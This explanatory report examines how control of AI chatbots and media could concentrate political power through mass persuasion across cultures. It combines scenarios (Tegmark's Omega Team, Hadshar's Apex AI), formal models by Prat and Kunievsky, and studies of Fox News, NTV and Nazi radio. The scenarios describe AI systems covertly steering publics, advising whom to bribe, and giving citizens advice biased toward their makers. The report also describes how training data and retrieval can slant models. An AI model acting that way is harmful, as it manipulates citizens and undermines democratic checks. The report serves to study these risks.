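# Concentration of Power through AI Control of Media and Mass Persuasion across Cultures

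## The concern and the terms it needs

A large language model, or model for short, is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and hold conversations. A chatbot is a product that runs on a model. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Some researchers and AI developers worry that whoever controls one of these systems, or the television channels and social media feeds that carry its output, could shift the beliefs of many peoples at once by adapting a message to each language and culture, and so gain political power without effective checks.

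Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash" their users, and admitted that this was an awkward thing for the head of such a company to say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the essay at length. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early paper on persuasion by AI, had similarly argued that if machines came to hold most of a society's persuasive power, people's beliefs might depend on the very small group who run them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further, suggesting that the AI systems people talk to most might come to determine almost everything they believe. These are all conjectures about the future, and testing them requires breaking the concern into parts.

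### Five claims

Concentration of power is a situation in which a few people can take the decisions that matter without effective checks. For AI persuasion to bring it about, five things have to be true:

1. A few people control a capable AI system or the channels it feeds.
2. The system can change minds.
3. It can do so in many languages, and for audiences with different prior leanings (the views and loyalties people already hold because of their culture, history or politics).
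4. The changes are large enough in real life to decide who governs.
5. Nothing stops it in time.

Part of the claim about control is easy to support. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of a United Nations panel on AI states that only a handful of actors have trained frontier models, the most capable of the day. But because there are several such actors, people can compare rival chatbots that disagree. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists continued commercial competition among the forces that might keep power spread out.

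In the second claim, "changing minds" means persuasion, which is changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, whether honest or dishonest. Manipulation is persuasion that deceives people or bypasses their judgement. The distinction matters for ethics and law, but the chain does not depend on it, because even honest persuasion could concentrate power if only one side could use it.

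Requiring that persuasion decide who governs may be too strict. 80,000 Hours uses "epistemic interference" to mean anything that erodes people's ability to understand what is happening and to act together in their own interests. Its examples include AI advisers subtly biased towards the companies that built them and intensive campaigns aimed at individual lawmakers. The organisation thinks such interference probably would not produce extreme concentration of power by itself. It could still help someone gathering money or force by keeping others from noticing or organising. This broader concern covers more cases but is harder to test, because a protest movement that never forms leaves no equivalent of an election's vote count.

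*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe. An argument for catastrophe also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. In politics, those means are rival parties, courts, journalists and elections, and persuasion may be unusually good at disabling them. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* borrows the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the likelihood of getting one's way despite resistance. Successful persuasion reduces that resistance, and the people who ought to act as a check may not see anything wrong.

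The claims are probably not independent, because a person who controls what the public hears is also better placed to weaken the regulator. Giving each claim a 70% chance and multiplying would put the whole chain at about 17%, but that calculation treats the claims as independent.

### Control of the channel, the content and the model

Someone who controls a channel, such as the owner of a television network or the company that ranks posts in a feed, decides what reaches an audience and how often. Someone who controls content, such as a covert campaign with a thousand fake accounts and an excellent text generator, writes the messages but has to find a way to get them in front of people. Someone who controls a model decides how it answers people's questions.

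Persuasive content may have little effect without a channel to distribute it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that skill at persuading does not bring unlimited reach, because platforms and messaging services can shut a persuader out. They add that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than its power to persuade each one. By that reasoning, a mediocre message on a dominant channel would persuade more people than a brilliant one that few people see.

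Control of a language model is newer. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Background Report AI workstream* (2026) describes language models as the new gatekeepers of information, but they fit the older categories badly. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) helps show why by separating epistemic power, which is control over raw data and information systems, from narrative power, which is the ability to shape opinion and behaviour through communication. A newspaper owner has mostly narrative power, while the developer of a popular chatbot has both, because the same product looks up the facts and words the conclusion.

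People may also defer to a chatbot in a way they do not defer to a channel. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for cases in which someone endorses a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it, and describes how this can cascade. A person first takes the system's word on which news sources are reliable, then forms other beliefs by trusting those sources. The system can therefore affect political beliefs without ever mentioning a candidate. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) list this kind of reliance as a risk alongside persuasion, and add feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas people and AI systems draw on. Both the reliance and the feedback loops can arise without anyone intending them.

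Chatbots are also harder to monitor than television. A regulator can record a channel all day, but people outside the company can see little of what a chatbot told a million people in private. Outsiders therefore have to run an audit, in which they put the same questions to the system under varied conditions and compare the answers.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that if only rich campaigns, companies or states can get the best systems, those users gain influence. Even if everyone can get them, the suppliers can gain influence, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

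### Where a model's views come from

In this report, a model's "views" are its slant, a consistent tilt in what a model (or a news outlet) says about a political or cultural matter, rather than views of the kind a voter holds. Researchers can measure this consistency. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, gave models 239 policy statements, each in 72 versions, and collected 30 answers to each version. On their scale, a score near 1 or −1 means the model reliably supports or opposes a policy, and a score near 0 means its answers are inconsistent.

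Slant starts with training data, the enormous body of text from which a model learns before its release. By learning to predict the next word in this text, the model learns patterns of opinion along with grammar. Ceron and colleagues compared the balance of opinion in the training text of three open model families with the models' own answers on eight policy issues, and found a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Each of the main training collections had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The correlation doesn't show that the text caused the slant, but Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, cite stronger evidence of causation from an experiment in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media (news that a government scripts or selects) made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

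Intervening at this stage doesn't require owning an AI company. Li and colleagues searched for state media in a large public collection of web text, of the kind developers train on. In English, state media made up only 0.19% of pages in 2025, but the share of state media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mostly because independent outlets blocked the programs that collect web pages, while the controlled outlets largely stayed open. The figures depend on which outlets count as controlled, since the database behind them moved the parent agency of Voice of America into that category in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%. State media make up a much larger share of pages in small languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, though not all of those pages come from controlled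 outlets.

Developers also intervene here. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes how its developers blocked web domains with links to Russian state media, whatever the language, and filtered Russian-language text on certain topics, reasoning that Russian law suppresses the alternatives. They cite Portal Kombat, a network of over 190 pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024. Their reasoning seems sound, but they were clearly choosing which political content the model would be trained on.

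The developer next adjusts the half-finished model by training it on example conversations, then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In the one model family for which Ceron and colleagues could examine this material, it contained less political content than the original training text but leaned further left, with left-leaning documents outnumbering right-leaning ones by 6.28 to one in the example conversations. The model's tilt was mostly in place before this adjustment, which preserved it. But Li and colleagues cite work in which deliberate adjustment with even small amounts of ideologically biased examples moved a model's positions, including on topics the examples didn't cover.

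The easiest way to steer a chatbot is through its system prompt, the standing instructions that its operator writes and users usually do not see. An operator can change the prompt in minutes without retraining the model. Hackenburg and colleagues used prompts to turn commercial models into persuaders, and in their experiments ChatGPT-4o both argued for policies and made harmless small talk.

Finally, many chatbots search the web when asked a question and base the answer on what they find. Li and colleagues tested this with questions about territorial disputes. When the system retrieved a country's state media, its answers moved towards that country's claims, and English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect.

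The developer and the operator largely control a model's adjustment and system prompt. But anyone who publishes enough can influence the model through its training data and web search, and governments publish a great deal, usually free of charge. A model's slant can therefore come from someone other than its owner.

### Two meanings of "cultural bias"

Writers on this subject use "cultural bias" for both an audience's prior leaning and a model's slant, and confusing the two leads to bad inferences. *Artificial Influence* draws on the work of the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, who wrote in 1953 that persuasion depends on the communicator, the content, the audience's predispositions and how long the response lasts. In these terms, prior leaning is one of the audience's predispositions and slant is part of the content.

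According to Li and colleagues, Russian media stress who controls Crimea in practice, while Ukrainian media stress who it belongs to under international law. A chatbot that gave the Russian framing in Russian and the Ukrainian framing in Ukrainian would show slant, which an audit could find without human participants. If the chatbot instead gave the same answer in both languages, and readers in Moscow accepted it while readers in Kyiv did not, the difference would come from the readers' prior leaning, and only a study of people could find it.

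Tailoring means adapting a message to an audience's language, culture or politics, and personalisation is tailoring to one individual. Tailoring makes deliberate steering harder to detect. A controller who understood the prior leanings of ten countries could push the same conclusion in all ten and vary only the arguments. An audit that compared conclusions across languages would then find the model consistent. A model whose answers differ by language may only be reflecting different newspapers in its training data, without anyone steering it. Comparing answers across languages therefore gives only weak evidence of whether someone is steering a model.

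### How an experiment measures persuasion

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for a bridge toll in an imaginary city. They recruit 1,000 residents, who rate their agreement with the toll from 0 to 100, with an average of 50. A computer then picks 500 of them at random to talk with a chatbot that argues for the toll. The other 500, the comparison group, chat with it about cooking. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including traits that nobody measured. Afterwards everyone rates the toll again, and the average is 58 in the group that discussed the toll and 51 in the comparison group.

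The percentage-point effect is the difference between the groups, 58 − 51 = 7. The persuaded group rose by 8 points, but the comparison group rose by 1 with no persuasion, perhaps because of a bad traffic jam that day. The effect is an average, so it would be 7 whether everybody moved by 7 points or one person in ten moved by 70 and the rest did not move. It does not mean that 7% of the city changed sides, since a resident who goes from 20 to 27 still opposes the toll.

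The estimate is also noisy. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4.5 to 9.5. That is precise enough to show that the chatbot persuades, but far too imprecise for finer questions. If adapting the argument to a culture added 1 point to the effect of a plain translation, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

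Four weeks later the researchers survey both groups again. The persuaded group now averages 54 and the comparison group 51, so 3 points of the original 7-point difference remain. This estimate is reliable only if the people who answer the second survey resemble those who don't, so careful studies compare dropout between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues, who used a similar design, surveyed their participants again after five to ten months and found that most of the effect had faded.

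Even if an effect lasts, its influence on average opinion depends on how many people it reaches. If one resident in twenty ever has such a conversation, a 3-point effect moves average opinion in the city by 0.15 points. The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude studies lasted a median of 14 minutes, with paid participants, and they concede that such conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere. The shift would be larger for a chatbot that people consult every day for years if the effects of repeated conversations add up, a question they leave to future work.

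## Scenarios and models of power gained through persuasion

No experiment can follow AI persuasion from a conversation to a change of government, so people have studied the whole process through written scenarios and mathematical models. Both methods can show which conditions the outcome depends on, but neither gives the probability of those conditions. Detailed scenarios also tend to seem more likely than vague ones, even though each added detail makes a scenario less likely.

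### The Omega Team

The most detailed scenario opens Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), and Nautilus reprinted it as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). A secret group inside an AI company, the Omega Team, builds a system called Prometheus that is good at programming AI systems, including better versions of itself. Prometheus improves enormously over one weekend. The team earns its first money by having it do small online tasks under thousands of fake identities, then starts producing animated series in every major language. Three months later, the entertainment business takes in over $100 million a day.

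Within a year of the launch, the team adds news channels around the world. They are free, carry no advertising and lose money by design. Entertainment profits pay for good reporters and unusually thorough local coverage, and viewers come to trust the channels. Competing networks can't compete profitably with better-funded free channels, and many sell to consortia that the team secretly controls.

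In countries with deep political divisions, the team gives each faction its own channel, which appears to have a different owner. Where possible, the team uses proxies to buy the channel a faction already watches, then improves it. Where governments censor, the team complies, under the internal slogan "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth." Prometheus advises the team on which politicians to flatter, which are safe to expose, and whom to bribe.

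About two years in, once audiences trust the channels, the main persuasion effort begins. The channels still reflect the hostility between countries such as India and Pakistan, but they tone it down. To defuse the conflict, the team releases separate historical documentaries in the two countries that give a more nuanced account of how it began. News stories explain who on the viewers' own side profits from the fighting, and popular shows include likeable characters from the other country. Online courses, tailored to each student's language, cultural background and starting level, serve the same purpose. Each video shifts the viewer's opinion a little and makes them want to watch the next.

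Support then grows for an agenda with seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to government social services, cuts to military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. The agenda sounds moderate, but its hidden aim is to wear down every existing centre of power. Tax cuts, spending cuts, free trade and open borders weaken states. Democracy gives the team's business empire more say over who leads, and socially responsible companies take over services that governments used to provide. Parties that adopt the slogans win landslides with candidates Prometheus selected. An alliance of the team's companies becomes a de facto world government, and orchestrated coups or uprisings topple the few dictators who hold out.

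Persuasion is only part of how the team gains power in this story. Its companies also invent better batteries and cancer drugs, hire people who lost their jobs and fund local schools. Tegmark notes that the poorest half of humanity had been earning about 4% of the world's income, so the companies could win votes by sharing a modest fraction of their profits. Even without the news channels, the story would be about a company that gains power through its wealth. The channels mostly help the companies defend their position. When old industries ask for help, the media portray them as dinosaurs begging for subsidies, and the opposition never agrees on what to demand.

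The plan works only if thousands of employees keep assuming that someone in another office makes the programmes, and nobody on the team defects. Prometheus must also be better than everyone at film-making, engineering, investing and politics while staying under the team's control, and every other company and government must remain far behind it for years.

The weekend leap is the biggest fictional convenience, because it makes the other conditions possible. Competitors would be watching a developer that improved gradually, as real ones have. Total secrecy also looks like a convenience. Columbia economist Andrea Prat recalls in *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* that the security chief of Peru's president Alberto Fujimori paid off most of the country's television networks and newspapers. That conspiracy covered only one country, yet it left detailed records linking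 payments to coverage.

Other parts of the plan need only money and patience. Anyone rich enough can run news at a loss, buy a faction's favourite channel or do what a censor asks. Hiding ownership is also realistic. In *Where do people get their news?*, Kennedy and Prat (2019) tried to identify who controlled the main news sources in 36 countries. They had to ask outside experts to check the results, and warned that they might still have missed some links.

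### Power without a coup

In an article for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes a scenario that doesn't depend on a secret team or a plan to take over the world. A fictional US company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, with rivals only months behind. The US government, afraid of losing to China, merges American AI development into a classified project under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

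In one scenario, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue by 2032. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its competitor Paradox AI, which would put 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems under one owner. The council's economic forecasts, which run on Apex technology, predict collapse if the merger is blocked. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, nearly all of them Apex or Paradox products, and the advisers argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest, after which the proposal is quietly dropped.

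Persuasion has to achieve much less in this scenario than in Tegmark's story. It has to defeat one regulatory decision, among people who already care about beating China, which is more plausible than winning landslides in nation after nation. But the scenario depends on both suppliers of advisers wanting the same thing. If Paradox had opposed the merger, millions of people would have heard the case against it from a chatbot they trusted.

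In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how elections might continue in such a country. Small groups inside the parties choose the nominees, increasingly using biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the best handouts wins, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what the public believes. She compares this with Russia, which holds elections but is not governed democratically.

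Governments today need their citizens' work and taxes, and anyone planning a coup or an invasion needs many people to cooperate. She argues that if AI systems could do nearly all work, most people would have nothing valuable to withhold. She expects competing AI-powered organisations to use tactics such as poisoning public opinion against their opponents. But if AI never advanced beyond its current abilities, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, as has happened before in history. So her scenario depends more on whether AI replaces human labour than on how persuasive chatbots are.

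Hadshar thinks voters who are getting richer and electing the candidates they like have still lost something, because even a generous welfare state would make worse decisions without real representation and deliberation. This is a judgement about the value of self-government, so a survey showing that voters are satisfied couldn't settle it.

Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, describe a similar but slower hollowing out of democracy. They are sceptical of the usual fear about AI-generated deception because, although generative AI made deceptive content cheaper to produce in the 2024 elections, adding more of it has little effect on an internet that is already full, and persuading people of what they already believe takes no sophisticated technology. The essay, which the *Journal of Democracy* also published in Spanish as *Los peligros reales de la IA para la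 democracia* (2026), concentrates on risks that may take years or decades to develop.

The first concern is that AI will break the feedback between rulers and the people they govern. When the US Federal Communications Commission consulted the public about net neutrality in 2017, it received 22 million responses. According to Jackson and Woolley, about a third came from automated accounts that telecoms companies had set up, and another third came from a single computer science student. These responses distorted what the regulator could learn about public opinion without having to change anyone's mind, and generative AI makes such responses cheaper to produce and harder to spot. Jackson and Woolley also worry about politicians and pollsters who use AI to simulate voters instead of listening to them, since a simulated voter can't argue back. They cite field experiments in which 500 American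 voters met to discuss divisive issues and their views moved closer together. Their suggestion that legislators would respond in the same way is a reasonable guess.

They also expect AI to widen inequality, leaving democracy as a façade, and chatbots to take readers and revenue from news organisations. The loss of readers and revenue matters most for control over what people believe, because a chatbot company could come to dominate a country's news without buying any newspapers if the existing ones closed.

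*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) describes government as a loop in which institutions take in information from the public, process it and respond. The paper places belief homogenisation, congested bureaucracy and power concentration at different points in the loop, as separate threats. This distinction is useful because a country could suffer badly from fake public comments even if its citizens' beliefs stayed as varied as ever.

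### How big an election could one owner overturn?

Stories like these are vague about how large the influence is. In *Media Power*, Prat (2018) sought to estimate an upper limit on it. He defines a media owner's power as the ability to get voters to elect someone they would have rejected if the reporting had been unbiased.

The central quantity is attention share, the fraction of an audience's news consumption that comes from one owner. If a voter follows four sources equally, each has a quarter of that voter's attention. A source's overall share is the average across all voters, so someone who gets all their news from one chatbot adds four times as much to its share as someone who uses it equally with three other sources.

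Suppose candidate B would win a share s of the vote under unbiased news, and an owner with attention share a wants candidate A to win. In the worst case, a fraction a of the electorate believes the owner's outlets completely and votes for A. B's vote then falls to (1 − a) × s. The owner can stop B as long as this is no more than one half, so the strongest B that the owner can stop has s = 1 / (2 × (1 − a)). Under unbiased news that candidate would have led A by 2s − 1, which simplifies to the formula in Prat's 2015 working paper of the same title:

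power = a / (1 − a), up to a maximum of 1

Power here means the largest lead the owner can wipe out, where 1 is a lead of 100 percentage points. The formula assumes that outlets hold a huge stock of news items, some favouring A and some B, in proportion to the candidates' merits. Honest outlets report all of them, while the biased owner suppresses everything that favours B. Each voter remembers one random item from the sources they follow, doesn't suspect suppression and votes for the candidate the item favours.

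In a country where everybody divides their attention equally between a television channel, a news website, a social media feed and a chatbot, the chatbot's owner has an attention share of 1/4 and a power of (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. The owner could turn an election that B would have won by 67% to 33% into a tie, because three quarters of 67% is 50%. If the same owner buys the social media feed, its attention share becomes 1/2 and its power (1/2) / (1/2) = 1. Even a candidate whom every voter preferred would get only half the vote if the owner opposed them. Doubling the attention share tripled the power, because the second source was also one of the three that had been telling voters the truth. In this example the result is the same if voters remember a very large number of items instead of one.

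Prat states that these are worst cases. Kennedy and Prat give a milder version in which only a fraction v of voters take the news at face value, while the rest see through the bias or switch to another source. Power is then (v × a) / (1 − v × a). The table applies this formula to the same country.

| Voters who take the news at face value | Lead the owner can overturn with one source in four | Lead the owner can overturn with two sources in four |
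|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33 points | 100 points |
| 25% | 7 points | 14 points |
| 8.5% | 2 points | 4 points |

Prat estimated the 8.5% figure from one study of how Fox News affected the 2000 US presidential election. Another study of the same channel implies a fraction several times as large, so the bottom row could easily be too low. Even so, the power in that row isn't trivial. Prat calculated that US presidential margins over the previous fifty years had a standard deviation of about 12 points. By his method, an owner who can overturn a 2-point lead would have about a 14% chance of being able to swing an election, and one who can overturn a 4-point lead about a 29% chance.

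An attention share of one quarter would be unusual. In Kennedy and Prat's 2017 survey data, the most powerful news organisation in the average country had about 12%. If committed partisans vote the same way whatever they hear, the power of the chatbot's owner depends on the chatbot's share of attention among other voters.

The first two years of the Omega Team's plan raise both numbers in Prat's milder formula. Free news and channels for each faction increase a, and scrupulous reporting increases v. As Prat assumes, the owner in the story cares only about politics and is willing to lose any amount of money. Prat leaves out rival owners who push the other way because they would only lower the limit. Only real elections can show whether rival persuaders cancel out in practice. Prat also assumes that viewers don't abandon a channel when it becomes biased, although a minority of Italian viewers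 did when Silvio Berlusconi was in power.

The measure doesn't fit chatbots well, because outsiders can't monitor a chatbot as they can a television channel. This makes it more likely that an owner could get near the upper limit without driving its audience away. The limit itself doesn't change, because it already assumes that the owner deceives everyone who listens.

Counting owners can also miss shared models. If the news website in the example wrote its articles with the chatbot company's model, any slant in the model could reach readers through both sources, but Prat's method would still count two owners. The method could also overstate the chatbot company's influence, because a chatbot that faithfully summarises newspapers is passing on the newspapers' influence. Prat acknowledged the same problem with news aggregators, which he counted as sources in their own right.

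A politician can also control media without owning them. In his later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Prat describes a politician who wants to bury a damaging story and has a limited budget for bribes or favours. Each outlet that stays silent gives up a scoop, so the politician has to compensate every one of them, and the total cost grows with the number of independent outlets. Applied to chatbots, the argument suggests that a politician could suppress a story cheaply in a country whose citizens rely on two or three AI companies for news, though an AI company that earns little from scoops might ask for a different price than a newspaper would.

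### What rulers do when persuasion is cheap

Prat's owner faces one election and knows which candidate it wants, whereas *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that stays in power and is unsure which policy it will prefer next. In each period there are two possible policies, and chance determines which one the elite prefers. It can carry out a policy only if at least half the public supports it. It can also shift public support, at a cost that grows faster than the size of the shift. Opinion then stays where it is until someone pays to move it again.

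An example with invented numbers illustrates this. The elite gains 1 in each period it gets its way, and shifting public support costs 25 times the square of the shift (as a fraction), so 10 points cost 0.25 and 20 points cost 1. Today 70% of people support the policy the elite wants, but there is a 50% chance that it will want the opposite next period. If the elite does nothing now, it gains 1 today. If its preference then flips, it would have to move opinion by 20 points, and the cost would cancel the gain. The next period is therefore worth 0.5 on average, for a total of 1.5.

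If the elite instead spends 0.11 today to bring support down to about 63%, a later reversal costs only 0.44. The next period is then worth 0.78 on average, which brings the total to 1.67. The elite gains by weakening support for a policy it currently favours, because opinion is cheaper to reverse when the public is more evenly divided.

Kunievsky proves the general result for an elite without rivals, which never moves opinion away from an even split and keeps it there once it reaches that point. He calls this the "polarization pull", where polarisation means how far the public is from agreeing. His main prediction about AI is that the elite will take bigger steps towards the split as persuasion gets cheaper.

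Kunievsky then adds a second elite with exactly opposite preferences, and the two alternate in power. If the public is evenly divided, the next elite to rule can win a majority at almost no cost. The ruling elite may therefore prefer to push opinion to a point where the cost of reversing it would equal the rival's entire gain. Kunievsky calls these points "semi-locks", and with the numbers above they lie at 30% and 70%. An elite that starts with 60% support and expects its rival to rule next would accept a cost of 0.25 to raise that support to 70%.

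Cheaper persuasion has an uncertain effect when elites compete. If the cost falls from 25 to 4 times the square of the shift, only unanimity deters the rival, and if it falls further, nothing does. When Kunievsky solved the game numerically over 600 periods, high costs left large regions where neither elite acted, and low costs drew society back towards an even split. In this model, competition between persuaders protects agreement only while persuasion remains fairly expensive.

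Kunievsky's single elite behaves differently from the Omega Team, which uses its media to calm conflicts and build large majorities. The team is assumed to have a fixed agenda, so it has no use for a public whose opinion is easy to reverse, while Kunievsky's elite values that flexibility because its wishes may change. He also finds that an elite has less reason to divide the public when it already has the policy it expects to keep wanting. With the same technology, a ruler with a settled ideology might therefore aim for consensus, and an opportunist for division.

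The model describes how people who already rule might use persuasion to keep getting their way, but not how anyone gains power. When there is a single elite, it never faces removal, and when there are two rivals, they alternate in power on a fixed schedule regardless of public opinion. Kunievsky also leaves out the harms of polarisation, such as political violence, which might make even a selfish elite hesitate. The cost of moving opinion is the same for every group and in every direction, so the model cannot represent a public that grows suspicious, or a country where one language community is much harder to persuade than another.

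## What past control of broadcasting and news feeds did to votes

Studies of radio, television and social media audiences show that some groups are easier to persuade than others, contrary to the assumption in Kunievsky's model. They also measure how many votes a slanted medium moved in actual elections, while scenarios and models provide only guesses.

### Accidents of reach

People choose what they watch, which makes a channel's influence hard to measure. In a survey from 2000 and 2001, 37.5% of Americans who had watched Fox News in the past week called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of everyone else. The channel may have converted some of its viewers, or Republicans may have been more likely to watch it.

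Researchers get around this by finding places where something unrelated to politics decided who could receive a medium. A hill may block a transmitter's signal in one village but not the next, or one cable company may sign a contract with a channel two years before its neighbour does. If the places were otherwise alike, this works like random assignment in an experiment, and a later difference in votes probably comes from the medium. Researchers adjust for the differences they can measure, then check for others with placebo tests, which look for an "effect" on elections held before the medium arrived. Finding one would mean that votes in those places were already diverging.

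DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, used the channel's uneven arrival on American cable to measure its effect on votes. Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996, and by November 2000 it was available in 20% of the towns they studied. Most towns had a single cable company with room for a limited number of channels, so access depended heavily on that company's dealings with Fox. AT&T Broadband, which had bought one of the first companies to sign up, offered the channel in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5%.

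Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 where Fox News was available. DellaVigna and Kaplan put the national effect at 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. That is much smaller than the 3.5-point swing in their sample over the same period, but it was probably enough to decide an election as close as the one in 2000. In placebo tests, towns that would later get Fox News had not been moving towards the Republicans between 1988 and 1996. An earlier draft of the paper reported no effect, which shows how easy it is to miss shifts of less than a point.

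The shift is larger as a share of the few people who watched. The persuasion rate is the share of people exposed to a message, and not already acting on it, who then do what it urges. Having Fox News on cable raised the share of residents who watched at least half an hour a week by 2.5 to 3.7 points, depending on the adjustments. Dividing the low estimate of the vote shift, 0.4 points, by 3.7 gives a persuasion rate of about 11%, and dividing the high estimate, 0.7 points, by 2.5 gives 28%. DellaVigna and Kaplan's full formula also corrects for turnout, which barely changes these figures. Counting anyone who remembers watching in the past week as a viewer lowers the rate to between 3% and 8%. Prat's 8.5% for voters who take the news at face value lies between the two sets of estimates.

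Republicans also gained about 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox News hardly covered, so the channel seems to have shifted voters' general outlook as well as their opinion of one candidate. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels. It had not shrunk by 2004, after viewers had had years to notice the slant.

*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) examines the reverse case, a channel the government did not control. During Russia's 1999 parliamentary elections, NTV was the only such national television channel, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. After adjustment for measurable differences, who could receive it was largely a matter of chance. Access to NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by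 3.8 points.

The government party's loss is more than ten times the shift that DellaVigna and Kaplan found for Fox News. Part of the reason may be that no other national channel gave NTV's viewers the same information. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya's 2009 working paper of the same title supports this explanation, since NTV had less effect on people who used alternative sources of political news or knew more about politics. A government that controls most of a country's television can evidently still lose many votes because of one channel it doesn't control.

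Silvio Berlusconi's commercial television network, Mediaset, reached some parts of Italy earlier than others in the early 1980s. Before 1985 it showed only light entertainment, according to a 2015 working paper by Durante, Pinotti and Tesei. The published version, *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), found that early access made people more likely to support Berlusconi's party at his first election, in 1994, and that the difference persisted for five elections. Heavy viewers, mostly the very young and the elderly, account for the difference. People who had watched as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, which Durante and colleagues think left them more open to populist rhetoric.

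It seems unlikely that anyone could have planned this a decade in advance. But the result matters for any theory that treats persuasion as argument, because viewers had no political argument to notice or reject.

### Nazi radio in friendly and hostile cities

German radio went from favouring the Weimar government to favouring the Nazis within a few years. Before 1929 it carried concerts, plays, lectures and almost no politics. When nationalists organised a referendum that year on renouncing the Treaty of Versailles, the government added political news slanted in its own favour and denied airtime to the Nazis and the Communists. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. The Nazis then took control of the stations and had five weeks to use them before the March election.

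*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) estimates radio signal strength across Germany from each transmitter's position and power and the surrounding terrain. Where people could hear the radio, the Nazi vote grew more slowly between 1928 and 1930 but faster between November 1932 and March 1933. The reversal appears even with signal strength fixed at a single date, so the spread of transmitters does not explain it. Of 156 placebo regressions on earlier elections, 3.2% were significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce.

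"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" estimates that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, instead of 18.2%, and 41% in March 1933, instead of 43.9%. The 1933 difference is about a quarter of what the party had gained since November 1932. These estimates assume a Germany with no radio at all, which extrapolates well beyond the differences between real districts. Where the rate of radio subscription was 8.2 points higher, the Nazis gained 1.8 points less in 1930 and 1 point more in 1933. The Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democrats' meetings in early 1933, so the estimate for that year describes the effect of propaganda alongside terror.

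Adena and colleagues calculate a persuasion rate of 36.8% for the 1930 message, which urged listeners not to vote for extremists, and 9.8% for the 1933 message, which urged them to vote Nazi. They point out that the 1933 campaign was shorter and aimed at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. They also cite research showing that discouraging people from voting for a party is easier than winning them over, because a discouraged voter can stay at home. They put the persuasion rate at 65% for NTV's message against the Russian government party and 12% for Fox News. A media owner may therefore find it easier to turn voters against a candidate than to win votes for one.

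Once the dictatorship was secure, elections no longer revealed what people thought, so Adena and colleagues used other measures of support. These included the number of Jews deported before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans denounced them, and the number of antisemitic letters that readers sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. In the average city, a radio signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 21% more deportations and 22% more letters.

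The average effects combine opposite effects in different cities. To measure earlier antisemitism, Adena and colleagues looked at cities that had a Jewish settlement in the fourteenth century and checked whether the inhabitants had carried out a pogrom during the Black Death. In cities with a pogrom in 1349, the effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times as large as in the average city. In cities without one, a stronger signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. They suggest that listeners who knew the broadcasts were false thought worse of the regime for making them, and may have become more willing to hide Jews.

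The reversal also helps separate two ways propaganda can work. Broadcasts might have changed what people believed, or they might only have shown existing antisemites that nobody would punish them. If only the second happened, radio might have had no effect in a tolerant city, but it would be unlikely to backfire there, so at least part of the effect was probably persuasion.

A pogrom almost six hundred years earlier is an indirect measure of listeners' attitudes in 1937, so Adena and colleagues repeated the test using the vote for an antisemitic party in May 1924. Radio again had a stronger effect where more people had been sympathetic, and it typically had no effect in the quarter of districts where the party's vote was lowest. The evidence that propaganda works better on sympathisers is therefore firmer than the evidence that it backfires on opponents, which comes mainly from the comparison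 based on medieval pogroms.

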